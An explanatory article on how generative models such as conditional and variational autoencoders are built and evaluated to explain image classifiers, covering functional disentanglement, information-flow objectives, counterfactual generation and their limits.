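# Disentanglement and functional disentanglement in generative models that explain classifiers

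## How a generative model is used to explain a classifier

In machine learning, disentanglement is the degree to which separate hidden variables of a model correspond to separate factors of variation in the data. In a model of face photographs, one variable might control the tilt of the head and another the length of the hair. Researchers have used this idea to find out what a trained classifier responds to. They train a generative model so that some of its hidden variables represent the information the classifier uses and the rest represent everything else. Then they change the first group and observe the classifier's output.

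"Functional disentanglement" means that variables are separated, as judged by what changing each one does rather than by their statistical dependence. The term has no settled usage. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models using Conditional Counterfactual Generation* (Martinsson, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, defined it for one family of generative models. Older work pursued the same aim under other names.

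### Where a heat map stops

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Given a chest X-ray, its output y = f(x) might be 0.8 for "fluid around the lungs" and 0.2 for "no fluid". A modern classifier can contain millions of numbers set during training, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why this X-ray got 0.8 rather than 0.3.

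The explanation should account for the classifier f, not the disease. If f has learned to rely on a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, a good explanation shows the marker. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires the explanation to come from the classifier's output, not the true classes. In its toy example, images vary in colour and shape (say, red or blue, circle or square), but the classifier responds only to colour, so the explanation should include colour and leave out shape.

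The usual way to explain a classifier is with a heat map, also called a saliency or attribution map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the output. One common method works backwards through the network to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. For an image of a red circle, the heat map for the colour classifier would highlight the circle. The heat map for a classifier that responded only to shape would highlight roughly the same area, because the circle's colour and shape are in the same pixels.

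Real images present the same problem. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heat map for a photograph that a classifier labelled "Northern Flicker", a woodpecker. The map highlights the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the colour of these features, their shape, or both. Heat maps for other birds also nearly always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species.

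In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters to users in a study of 1,150 people. Participants studied images together with a classifier's predictions, some with heat maps and some without, and then predicted the classifier's output on new images without heat maps. In a task where the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, the best of six heat-map methods raised participants' accuracy in the last session from about 63% to 84%. Some methods also helped with a task on leaves, but none helped with a third task, where the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

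Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox task failed because the highlighted regions looked so alike in both classes. Learning that the ears matter is little use to someone who needs to know whether the classifier responds to pointed ears or broad ones. Their evidence is a correlation across three tasks, only one of which failed, so it is merely suggestive. Heat maps also have a separate weakness. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that some methods are insensitive to the parameters of the model they are meant to explain. Even a perfectly faithful heat map could not show whether a classifier was responding to the colour or the shape of a red circle.

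### Changing the input instead

One way to explain a classifier's output is to show a counterfactual, a version of the input that shows what would have to differ for the classifier to give another output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have granted it at £45,000. In the paper's definition, a counterfactual changes the score by giving certain variables new values, ideally as close as possible to the old ones, while all other variables stay constant. One can make and check such a statement without looking inside the bank's model.

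A loan applicant already understands a variable such as income, but an image is made of pixels, and no single pixel represents colour or shape. Changing one variable while holding all the others constant therefore doesn't work for images, since changing a circle's colour means changing hundreds of pixels together while keeping its outline fixed. Changing the raw data directly can also produce examples that never occur. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that he would have got the loan with a negative number of late payments.

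The explainer needs a model of the data with controls that correspond to something larger than a pixel, and some assurance that adjusting them produces a plausible image. Generative models offer both, to a degree. Early work used variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, and more recent work has turned to diffusion models, as *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describes. The autoencoder family is the easiest to follow, and the main ideas about disentanglement developed around it.

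### Autoencoders, plain and variational

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input x into a short list of numbers, called latent variables or latents. The decoder g turns those numbers back into something of the same form as x. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Because the list is too short to hold a copy of the input, the encoder has to find numbers that let the decoder rebuild it.

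In Martinsson's first experiment, each data point was a set of 400 values drawn from a normal distribution and sorted in ascending order. Only two parameters, the mean and variance, described the distribution behind each set. Martinsson gave the autoencoder five latents to test whether the method would still work with more than it needed.

A plain autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input, so nothing constrains the space between the points it has encoded. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that the latents may gather in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. This is harmless for compression, but explanation requires changing the latents, and a change that lands in an empty region may decode to nonsense.

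The variational autoencoder, or VAE, deals with this by adding probability. Write z for the latents, all of them for now. Before training, the designer fixes a prior p(z), a distribution that the latents ought to follow, usually a set of independent bell curves centred on zero. The encoder then returns a small cloud of likely latents for each input, written q(z|x), in place of a single point. Training maximises

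average of log p(x|z) over z drawn from q(z|x), minus KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder rebuilds x well from latents drawn from the cloud. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the cloud differs from the prior, and is zero when they match. If an input's cloud in one latent has the same spread as the prior but is centred at 2 instead of 0, the penalty is 2 (in natural-log units). This penalty brings the clouds closer together and fills in the gaps. *Machine Learning* (2025) therefore describes every draw from the prior as corresponding to a valid sample, though in practice this is more an aim than a guarantee.

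The prior's independence matters for explanation because, if the latents really are independent, changing one while holding the others fixed still gives a combination that is plausible under the model. However, independence and the data together do not determine what each latent represents, since many different sets of independent latents can fit the same data equally well.

### Giving the decoder the classifier's output

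A conditional generative model gives its decoder an extra value, often a label, alongside the latents. *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training* (2016) describes an early model of this kind that learns to separate the factors tied to the labels from all other variation. A generative model has to keep the other variation, which an ordinary classifier can discard, because the decoder must produce the whole image.

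Martinsson replaced the label with the output y of the classifier f, so that the decoder computes g(z, y). A model conditioned on true diagnoses would show how diseased lungs differ from healthy ones, whereas one conditioned on y should show what f treats as disease, including its mistakes. After training, the user encodes an image, keeps z, replaces y with a requested output ỹ, and decodes. The decoded image is meant to be a counterfactual, and producing it takes a single pass through the network.

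O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead divide the latents into relevant latents α, which should hold what the classifier uses, and remaining latents (β in their paper, z here), which hold all other variation. Their decoder gets no output from the classifier. In the toy case, α comes to control colour and z comes to control shape, and only changing α changes the classifier's output.

With either arrangement, separation can fail in more than one way. Suppose the input is a red circle and the conditional variable is set to "blue". If z also encodes colour, the decoder can still return the red circle. If the conditional variable also encodes shape, the decoder may return a blue square. The classifier would label the square "blue", and a person reading the explanation would wrongly conclude that shape had affected the classification.

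### Two ways to look for leftover information

Researchers often test what information a set of latents contains by training a probe, a small model that predicts one quantity from them. Martinsson did this with the 400-value data, where the model under study estimated the mean of each bell curve. Two conditional autoencoders received that estimate directly, so z did not need to contain it. For the autoencoder trained only to reconstruct, the probe still recovered the estimate from z with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second was also trained to generate examples for which the model under study gives the requested output, and its R² was only 0.14. Both figures are averages over 20 datasets, and the second varied considerably between datasets.

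A high probe score means that the information is present. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that anything downstream uses it. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may have been too simple to find it.

Mutual information puts a number on the same sort of question without committing to a particular probe. It measures how much knowing one quantity tells about another. For relevant latents and the classifier's output, it is

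I(α; y) = average of log [ p(α, y) / (p(α) p(y)) ].

In the toy example, half the images are red and half are blue, and the classifier is always certain. Red occurs with the output "red" in half of all cases. If colour and output were independent, that pair would occur in only a quarter. The ratio is 2, and the same holds for blue, so the mutual information between colour and output is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. The mutual information between shape and output is 0 bits, provided that circles are as common among the red images as among the blue.

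That proviso matters because if every red image in the collection were a circle and every blue one a square, shape would also carry 1 bit of information about the output, even though the classifier does not use shape. Mutual information generally measures correlation, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge, and interpreting it as a measure of causation requires further assumptions.

### One latent per factor, and the different thing explanation needs

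Disentanglement was originally a more general aim. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, proposed that the success of learning algorithms depends largely on how well their representation of the data separates the underlying factors that produced it. Strict disentanglement requires one latent per factor. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, gives the example of a turning face, for which exactly one component of the representation should change while those for eye colour and hair length stay fixed. Cunningham adds that disentanglement has no universal definition. Looser versions allow each factor a few dimensions of its own.

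A latent's disentanglement score also depends on which factors someone chose beforehand to compare it with. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports a latent that tracked how fast an observer was moving, regardless of direction. This latent looks entangled when compared with velocity along each axis, because it shares information with all the axes, but it looks disentangled when compared with speed and heading.

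Explaining a classifier requires less than full disentanglement. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues state explicitly that they want to separate the classifier-relevant aspects of the data from the irrelevant ones, not to match each latent to one meaningful feature. If the toy images also varied in size and position, the remaining latents could mix shape, size and position in any way without making the explanation of a colour classifier worse.

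Functional disentanglement also differs from disentanglement in the original sense because the dividing line depends on the classifier as well as the data. Bengio and colleagues had already observed that only some of the factors behind the data are relevant to any one task. If the colour classifier is replaced with one that responds to shape, colour belongs in z instead of α, even though the images are the same. A classifier may also respond to something that isn't a single factor, such as the total amount of red in an image, which depends on both colour and size. A model with separate latents for colour and size would be well disentangled in the original sense, but a model with a single latent for "amount of red" would arguably explain that classifier better, despite scoring worse on disentanglement.

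Agreeing that a generative model should separate what the classifier uses from everything else does not settle how to test whether it has. Suppose nearly all the red images in a collection are circles, and the model has α controlling colour and z controlling shape. Changing z never changes the classifier's output, which looks like success. But a probe can predict the output from z most of the time, because shape usually predicts colour in these images, and that looks like failure.

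## Relevance as causal influence on the classifier's output

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues count a latent as relevant if setting it to a new value changes the classifier's output. By that standard, the model with colour in α and shape in z succeeds, even though a probe can predict the output from z. However, the theory assumes that the latents are independent, which fits poorly with a dataset in which nearly all red images are circles.

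### A causal graph with four variables

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use a graph with four variables: the relevant latents α, the remaining latents z, the input x and the predicted class Y. Arrows run from α to x, from z to x, and from x to Y. Y is a single class rather than a list of probabilities. If the classifier gives an X-ray a probability of 0.8 for fluid around the lungs, then Y is "fluid" with a probability of 0.8.

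The graph follows from three principles. Its arrows should describe how the data come about, not just which quantities tend to occur together. The explanation should come from the classifier's output, so the graph leaves out the image's true class. It also needs a causal path from x to Y, because the classifier computes its output Y from the input x.

In the graph, α and z have the same position, each with no causes and a single arrow to x. The relevance of α comes from the two functions that the arrows represent, the decoder g and the classifier f. The decoder has to learn to make α control whatever the classifier responds to.

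### Information flow

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. In causal inference, "do" marks this difference. p(rain | needle low) is the chance of rain when someone sees a low needle, and p(rain | do(needle low)) is the chance when someone has set it low. A measure of relevance should use the second kind of probability.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues wanted a measure that captures every kind of dependence and works when the influence passes through another variable, as the influence of α passes through x. The first requirement rules out the average causal effect, which compares the mean outcome under two settings. Suppose a classifier's three classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and changing a latent moves the output from always 2 to an even mix of 1 and 3. The mean is still 2, so the average causal effect is zero even though the classifier's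 behavior has changed considerably.

They settled on information flow, which Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined in 2008. For the relevant latents and the predicted class, it is

I(α → Y) = average over α of Σ p(Y | do(α)) log [ p(Y | do(α)) / p̄(Y) ],

where the sum runs over the classes and p̄(Y) is the average of p(Y | do(α′)) over all settings α′. The formula compares the outputs that follow from one particular setting of α with the outputs that follow from setting α at random. For colour in the toy case it gives 1 bit, the same value as the mutual information.

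In this graph, the causal influence of α on Y always equals their mutual information, I(α; Y). Observing a variable and setting it can lead to different predictions about an outcome when something else affects both, as air pressure affects both barometer readings and rain. Nothing in the graph affects α, so that difference does not arise here. Formally, p(Y | α) can replace p(Y | do(α)) if deleting the arrows that leave α leaves no connection between α and Y. The only arrow attached to α goes to x, so deleting it disconnects α from Y. With this replacement, the denominator in the expression for causal influence becomes p(Y), and the whole expression becomes I(α; Y).

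Interpreting I(α; Y) as the causal influence of α on Y requires α and z to be independent. If they shared a common cause, observing α would also give information about z, and I(α; Y) would include influence that belongs to z. The prior makes α and z independent within the model, and the causal interpretation depends on accepting both the prior and the graph.

Estimating causal influence means running the experiment described in its definition. The computer draws a value of α from the prior, combines it with many random draws of z, decodes each combination into an image and averages the classifier's probabilities over those images. It then repeats this for other values of α. In the experiments on handwritten 3s and 8s, each training step used 100 values of α with 25 draws of z for each, or 2,500 generated images.

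### The training objective

Influence alone would be a poor goal, because a decoder could satisfy it with images that look nothing like the data. The method therefore trains the decoder to maximise

I(α; Y) + λ · D,

where D measures data fidelity, the similarity between generated and real examples, and λ sets its weight. With a variational autoencoder, D is the quantity that such a model maximises anyway. The classifier stays fixed throughout. The method needs its class probabilities and their gradients, meaning how each probability responds to small changes in the input, but it needs no labels for features such as hair length.

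This objective only indirectly discourages z from influencing the output. The information that all the latents together carry about Y is the sum of I(α; Y) and the information z adds once α is known, and this sum can't exceed the uncertainty in Y. If α determined the output completely, z would add nothing. In practice α falls somewhat short of that, so z can retain some influence.

Another way to write the influence term is

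I(α; Y) = H(Y) − average of H(Y | α),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Influence is thus the drop in uncertainty about the output that comes from knowing α, with the effect of z averaged out.

### Other ways to count influence

Averaging over z can hide an influence that depends on z. Suppose a classifier accepts red circles and blue squares and rejects blue circles and red squares, with all four equally common. Whether the colour is set to red or blue, the classifier accepts half the time if the shape is left to chance. If α holds only colour, I(α; Y) is therefore 0, even though changing the colour of any image reverses the output.

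In their supplement, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare four versions of the influence term. The versions differ in whether the relevant latents are measured together or one at a time, and in whether the other latents vary or are held at known values. The last two columns below give the results in bits for the classifier just described.

| Version | Quantity | α holds colour, z holds shape | α holds colour and shape |
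|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, unconditional (the one they use) | I(α; Y) | 0 | 1 |
| Separate, unconditional | average of I(αᵢ; Y) | 0 | 0 |
| Joint, conditional | I(α; Y given z) | 1 | 1 |
| Separate, conditional | average of I(αᵢ; Y given all other latents) | 1 | 1 |

This version of the causal influence measure gives colour alone 0 bits and colour and shape together 1 bit, so training favours moving shape into α as well. But a flexible decoder can instead learn a single latent that switches between accepted and rejected combinations, and leave colour in z. That latent also scores 1 bit, although most people would struggle to name what it controls.

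The conditional versions detect the influence of colour straight away, but they equal the unconditional ones plus a term that rewards latents for depending on each other among images with the same output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this dependence with paintings at an auction. Beauty and historical value may be independent in general, but if a painting sold and has no historical value, it is probably beautiful. Such dependence is natural between factors that people would recognise, but the learned latents often won't be factors of that kind, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues hesitate to reward it. They think the separate, unconditional version may make it easier to show what each latent does.

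### A linear classifier, worked through

The objective is easiest to check on a classifier whose workings are already known. Take data with two features, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve, so that the points form a round cloud. The classifier looks at a point's position along one direction, given by an arrow a of length 1, and

P(Y = 1 | x) = Φ(a · x).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at 0. The decoder is linear and adds no noise. Changing α moves the point along a unit vector, and changing z moves it along a second vector perpendicular to the first. Ideally, the vector for α would be parallel to a.

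Let θ be the angle between the two. The classifier's score for a generated point is then α cos θ + z sin θ. If someone sets α and leaves z to chance, the score follows a bell curve with mean α cos θ and variance sin² θ. Averaging Φ over that curve gives

P(Y = 1 | do(α)) = Φ( α cos θ / √(1 + sin² θ) ).

| Angle θ | P(Y = 1) when α = 1 | Uncertainty left when α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.84 | 0.63 bits |
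| 45° | 0.72 | 0.86 bits |
| 90° | 0.50 | 1 bit |

Misalignment reduces the influence of α in two ways. The numerator shrinks because moving along a misaligned direction changes the score less, and the denominator grows because z also changes the score, which makes the effect of α less distinct. At 45 degrees the two latents have equal influence, and at 90 degrees only z has any.

Proposition 3 of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues extends this to any number of features, with as many latents as features and one relevant latent. It fixes the length of the decoder's arrows and allows some noise. For every positive λ, the objective reaches its maximum when the arrow for α is parallel to a and the arrows for the remaining latents are perpendicular to a and to each other.

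The proof uses the formula above. Because the round cloud is symmetric, the classifier assigns each class half the time, and H(Y) is 1 bit regardless of the decoder's arrows. Only H(Y | α) can change, and it falls as the fraction inside Φ grows. That fraction is largest when the α arrow is parallel to a and the others are perpendicular to it. The fidelity term is optimal whenever the arrows are perpendicular to each other and have the right length. The same arrangement therefore satisfies both terms, so the solution does not depend on λ. The remaining latents can still rotate among themselves without affecting the result.

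This is reassuring about the objective, but the conditions are favorable because the decoder is linear, the features are uncorrelated, and a single direction captures everything the classifier does.

### When influence and fidelity conflict

A classifier with two conditions already breaks the agreement. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take the same round cloud and a classifier that accepts a point only if it scores well along two perpendicular directions, a₁ and a₂:

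P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a₁ · x) · σ(a₂ · x),

where σ is an S-shaped curve like Φ. If a₁ points right and a₂ points up, the classifier accepts the upper right quarter of the plane. The model has two relevant latents and no remaining ones.

The influence term pulls both arrows towards the diagonal between a₁ and a₂, while the fidelity term pulls them apart until they are perpendicular. Suppose the classifier has a sharp boundary and the decoder adds no noise. When the arrows are perpendicular, the generated points form a round cloud like the real data, and the classifier accepts a quarter of them. Because α determines each point exactly, the influence equals the entropy of the classifier's output, about 0.81 bits. When both arrows lie on the diagonal, the generated points all fall on a single line and the classifier accepts half of them, so the influence rises to 1 bit.

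So the decoder can increase its measured influence by misrepresenting the data. It never generates a point that meets only one of the two conditions, and a person would need to see such points to learn that there are two. Its score of 1 bit is also higher than the 0.81 bits of uncertainty in the classifier's output on the real data. A large I(α; Y) therefore means little without a check on the decoder's fidelity to that data.

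In the simulations by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the best arrows lie near the diagonal when λ is small and move apart as λ grows. Even a large λ doesn't assign one latent to each condition, because once the arrows are perpendicular, rotating them together changes neither the fidelity nor the joint influence.

### Choosing the number of latents and λ

The user has to choose the number of relevant latents, the number of remaining latents, and the weight given to fidelity. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues propose treating fidelity as a requirement and maximizing the relevant latents' causal influence on the classifier's output subject to it.

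In their procedure for choosing λ and the number of each type of latent, the user first trains the model for fidelity alone, without the classifier, using only remaining latents and adding more until fidelity stops improving. This gives the total number of latents and a target for fidelity. The user then converts one remaining latent into a relevant one and raises λ until fidelity is close to the target again. The user repeats this step until the influence term levels off, and keeps the settings from just before that point.

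Raising λ after each conversion matters because a larger α shifts the balance between the two terms. The stopping rule favours few relevant latents, so a user who ends up with two can infer that a third would have added little. But "levels off" and "close to the target" are matters of judgement.

### Digits and clothing

The first experiment explained a small image classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The classifier was 99.6% accurate on test images. With λ set to 0.05, the procedure selected one relevant latent, α, and seven remaining ones. Changing α altered the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 and changed the classifier's output. Changing the remaining latents altered features such as slant and thickness but not the output.

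A version with the digits 1, 4 and 9 used two relevant and two remaining latents. In one series of images, increasing the first relevant latent gradually closed the open top of a 4 until it became a 9, while the stem stayed in place.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and a classifier that distinguished T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. Their generative model had two relevant latents and four others. They measured a large information flow to the classifier's output from the relevant latents and a small one from the others. They also encoded validation images, replaced one latent with a random draw from the prior, decoded the result and checked the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell considerably when the replaced latent was relevant and hardly at all when it wasn't. The paper presents both results as bar charts, without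 numerical values.

The accuracy test is the more informative of the two. Training maximised information flow from α, so a large flow mostly confirms that training worked. The accuracy test replaces a latent in an encoded photograph, so it uses real images and measures a quantity that isn't part of the training objective. However, it still relies on the decoder, and it counts any change that affects the classifier, whether or not a person would see it as a reason.

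The supplement reports that after training, I(α; Y) for the clothing model was 1.03 nats (natural-log units), while the maximum for three classes is log 3, or about 1.10. Knowing α therefore left at most 0.07 nats, or about 0.1 bits, of uncertainty about the output. A known inequality limits the error rate of the best guess to half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only α could predict the classifier's output with an error below 5%. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the relevant latents explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. Strictly, the bound applies to generated images, and it extends to real ones only as far as the two are alike.

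They also varied the size of the networks. With 8 filters per layer instead of 64, changing a relevant latent still changed the classifier's output and changing a remaining one didn't, but the generated clothes only weakly resembled the originals. Checking only whether the relevant and remaining latents were separated would not have revealed this poor fidelity.

### An independent replication

Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, rebuilt the method as a course project at the University of Amsterdam. The published code didn't work when they began, so they wrote most of their own. They reproduced the image results, extended the measurements of information flow and accuracy to both sets of digits, and found the same pattern.

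They also programmed the procedure for choosing the settings, which the original code lacked, and had to define "levels off" and "close" themselves. For the 3s and 8s, their version selected one relevant latent, nine remaining ones and a λ of 0.001, compared with one, seven and 0.05 in the original. The explanations were much the same. The number of relevant latents is the setting that matters most to a reader of the explanation, and one was enough both times, but this was an easy case with two classes.

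Verhoeven and colleagues found that training with the method took between 4.7 and 6.4 times as long as training a plain variational autoencoder with the same architecture. The model for 3s and 8s took about 34 minutes to train, while the classifier it explained took just over one. Training is slower because the computer has to generate and classify thousands of extra images at every step.

Verhoeven and colleagues then tried text, with a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and was 84% accurate. The decoder in a variational autoencoder for text can learn to ignore the latents, and preventing this requires slower training. The text model took more than five hours to train even without the influence term. Including the term from the start would have been too slow, so they trained the text model first and tried to add the term afterwards. No version kept improving its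 influence beyond three passes through the data, and the relevant latents never separated from the rest.

It isn't clear how much of this failure is due to the method. The image models were trained on both terms from the start, whereas the text model had to reorganise latents it had already learned to use in another way. The text model was also a small recurrent network, which larger and more capable language models have since replaced. The attempt does show that success on small greyscale images doesn't automatically carry over to text.

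### The objection from unmeasured confounding

A more basic objection concerns the word "causal". Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, agree that an explanation should identify features that make a difference to the output when someone changes them, and that these should be features people understand, such as fluid in the lungs or the shape of a wing, rather than pixels. But they argue that using such features creates a problem that many causal methods assume does not exist.

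Suppose pneumonia causes two visible signs on an X-ray and the classifier responds to only one of them. The other sign will still correlate with the classifier's output, because the disease produces both. This is called confounding, where a common cause makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. Analysts can adjust for a common cause they have recorded, but they usually can't know that their list of features is complete. Lighting, for example, may affect the output without anyone recording it. Sani and colleagues argue, in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, that methods which assume there is no such unmeasured confounding can reach badly wrong conclusions.

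Sani and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they appeared more often alongside circles. After training a classifier on these images, the researchers left circles off the list of features, as an analyst might by mistake, and rectangles then looked important. Their method searches for causal graphs that fit the pattern of dependence in the data and allows for hidden common causes. It correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and attributed the link with rectangles to something missing from the list.

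O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' proof needs the disputed assumption because it treats observing α as equivalent to setting it. The assumption is defensible here, though, because a generative model can carry out an intervention, while Sani and colleagues have to infer its effect from a fixed set of images. The computer picks α at random, independently of z, and then generates the image, so no hidden factor can influence the choice. Hidden factors can't affect the classifier's output after that either, because it depends only on the image. Sani and colleagues make this last point about pixels, and they suggest that realistic altered X-rays could one day be used to test causal claims like theirs.

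The reply defends the claim that α affects the output, but a person can still give α the wrong name. A decoder trained on the simulated images might learn one latent that adds both a circle and a rectangle, because the two often appear together. Setting that latent would change the output, and someone who called it "the rectangle latent" would draw the same false conclusion as the analyst who forgot about circles. Sani and colleagues raise a related worry that the features autoencoders learn may not correspond to anything a user recognises. Their alternative requires someone to label the features in every image, and its search sometimes can't tell a cause from a confounded feature.

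The generative model can also include the confounding. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) use a graph in which both named attributes, such as baldness in photographs of faces, and unobserved factors cause the latents. They train a small network to shift the latents of an existing image generator so that a chosen attribute changes. Related attributes may change as well, which they consider more realistic than changing one attribute alone. The altered faces may well be more plausible, but when the classifier's output changes, the user can't tell which altered attribute was responsible.

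## Functional disentanglement as control by a conditional variable

In the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, training has to determine which latents should influence the classifier. Another group of methods gives the decoder the classifier's output directly, as a separate input called the conditional variable. The user changes this value and looks at the new image. The separation succeeds if the change in the image makes sense to a person and doesn't depend on the values of the latents.

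*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning with handwritten digits. An image combines class-related features (which digit it is) with residual features (the handwriting), and a counterfactual should change only the class-related ones. An ordinary generative model mixes both kinds in its latents, so changing the latents tends to change both. If the decoder receives the class as a separate input, the latents ideally hold only the handwriting, and the user can keep them fixed while changing the class to get another digit.

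Cao and colleagues also object that the user has to train a new generative model for every classifier, and that the architecture needs careful design or the conditional information gets lost. They were promoting their own method, but other researchers have run into the second problem too.

### Progressive Exaggeration

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) explains classifiers with two classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". An encoder turns a photograph x into latents z, and a generator g produces a new image from z and a requested probability ỹ. A user who raises ỹ in steps from 0 to 1 should see the same face with a gradually broader smile. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and the generator receives the number of the interval that contains ỹ. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021), which builds on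 this method, notes that generators of this type usually handle discrete conditions better than continuous ones.

Singla and colleagues set three requirements. Generated images should look like real data, the classifier should give them the requested probability, and the change should be reversible. To meet them, the generator's training minimises

adversarial term + KL(ỹ ‖ f(g(z, ỹ))) + 100 · |x − g(z, y)| + 100 · |x − g(z̃, y)|.

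The adversarial term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones while the generator learns to make that harder. The discriminator also receives the bin number, so an image has to look realistic for the requested probability. The KL term penalizes differences between the requested probability and the classifier's response. If the user requests 0.9, the penalty is about 0.23 when the classifier returns 0.6 and zero when it returns 0.9.

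The third term measures ordinary reconstruction, with the classifier's original output y as the condition. For the fourth term, the encoder turns the changed image into new latents z̃, and the generator decodes them with y. The result should match the original photograph. A generator that turned one person into another while adding a smile would do badly on this term, because the changed image would no longer show whose face to restore.

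The experiments used about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with classifiers for smiling and for age, and about 224,000 chest X-rays, with a classifier for an enlarged heart. The classifier's response followed the requested probability almost perfectly for age and less closely for smiling and heart size. A face-recognition model accepted the changed face as the same person in 85% of cases for smiling and 72% for age. In the X-rays, the heart grew as the requested probability rose, which fits the definition of the disease. But the generator did not reliably preserve details such as the shape of the collarbones. Someone who saw only the generated images couldn't tell whether the collarbones had changed because the classifier uses them or because the generator had failed to copy them.

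Singla and colleagues also varied the weights of the terms for the age classifier. With no weight on the third and fourth terms, the face-recognition model never matched the changed face to the original person. With no weight on the KL term, it matched 99% of faces, compared with 72% at a weight of 1. The generator may simply have been making smaller changes, since a face that hardly changes is easy to recognise. The match rate also varied erratically as the KL weight increased further, reaching 97% at a weight of 10 and falling to 42% at 100.

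### When one control changes two things

A control that changes two attributes at once would count as entangled in the original sense, but it can be exactly right for explaining a classifier. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling face was male, and another on photographs balanced by gender. When they requested "not smiling" from the generator for each classifier, the apparent gender changed in 35% of images for the first classifier and 8% for the second, according to a separate gender classifier. When they requested "smiling", the figures were 12% and 7%.

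The first classifier had probably learned to use gender as evidence of a smile, so a faithful explanation should change both attributes. However, a generator can also learn such a link from its own training images, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. A changed attribute is therefore evidence about the classifier only if the generator's training data don't contain the same link.

People mostly missed the effect. Online workers looked at series of generated faces and judged whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time. In another task, they named the changing attribute correctly 99% of the time for smiles but only 50% of the time for a fringe. The conditional variable can therefore have a measurable effect that few people can interpret.

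Using a single control for everything the classifier uses also limits what a person can learn. Ghandeharioun and colleagues object that most such methods assume a single path from one class to the other, although a classifier may produce the same output for several distinct reasons.

### Why a decoder can ignore the conditional variable

In *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders for Visual Counterfactuals*, Vercheval and Pižurica (2021) used a different kind of generative model and didn't include the classifier in the training loop. They computed its probabilities once, stored them, and supplied them to both the encoder and the decoder. Their method therefore needs no gradients from the classifier, which is convenient when the classifier is slow or complicated. But training doesn't check whether changing the condition changes the classification.

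Vercheval and Pižurica's model is a variational autoencoder with its latents arranged in layers. The first layer holds coarse features, and later layers add finer detail. Layering gives sharper pictures than a single layer, but it made the obvious way of producing a counterfactual mostly ineffective. They encoded photographs of faces, replaced the stored probability with one for the opposite sex, and decoded. The classifier, which was 98.5% accurate on real photographs, changed its output in only 13.9% of cases.

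The same conditional variable worked well when the model generated new faces. The problem came from the latents of the encoded photograph. Training for reconstruction had made the fine layers so specific that they nearly determined the picture by themselves and overrode any change in the coarse layer.

Vercheval and Pižurica responded by introducing a setting, r, to reduce the influence of the encoded details. It equals 1 during training, and the user lowers it to produce a counterfactual. At 0, only the coarsest layer still carries information from the photograph, and the model fills in the rest. The success rate rose to 71% at r = 0.8, 96% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.

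The drawback is that the model now generates details that it used to copy. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, was 48 for plain reconstructions and 66 for counterfactuals at r = 0. Some of the differences between a photograph and its counterfactual may therefore be unrelated to the classifier.

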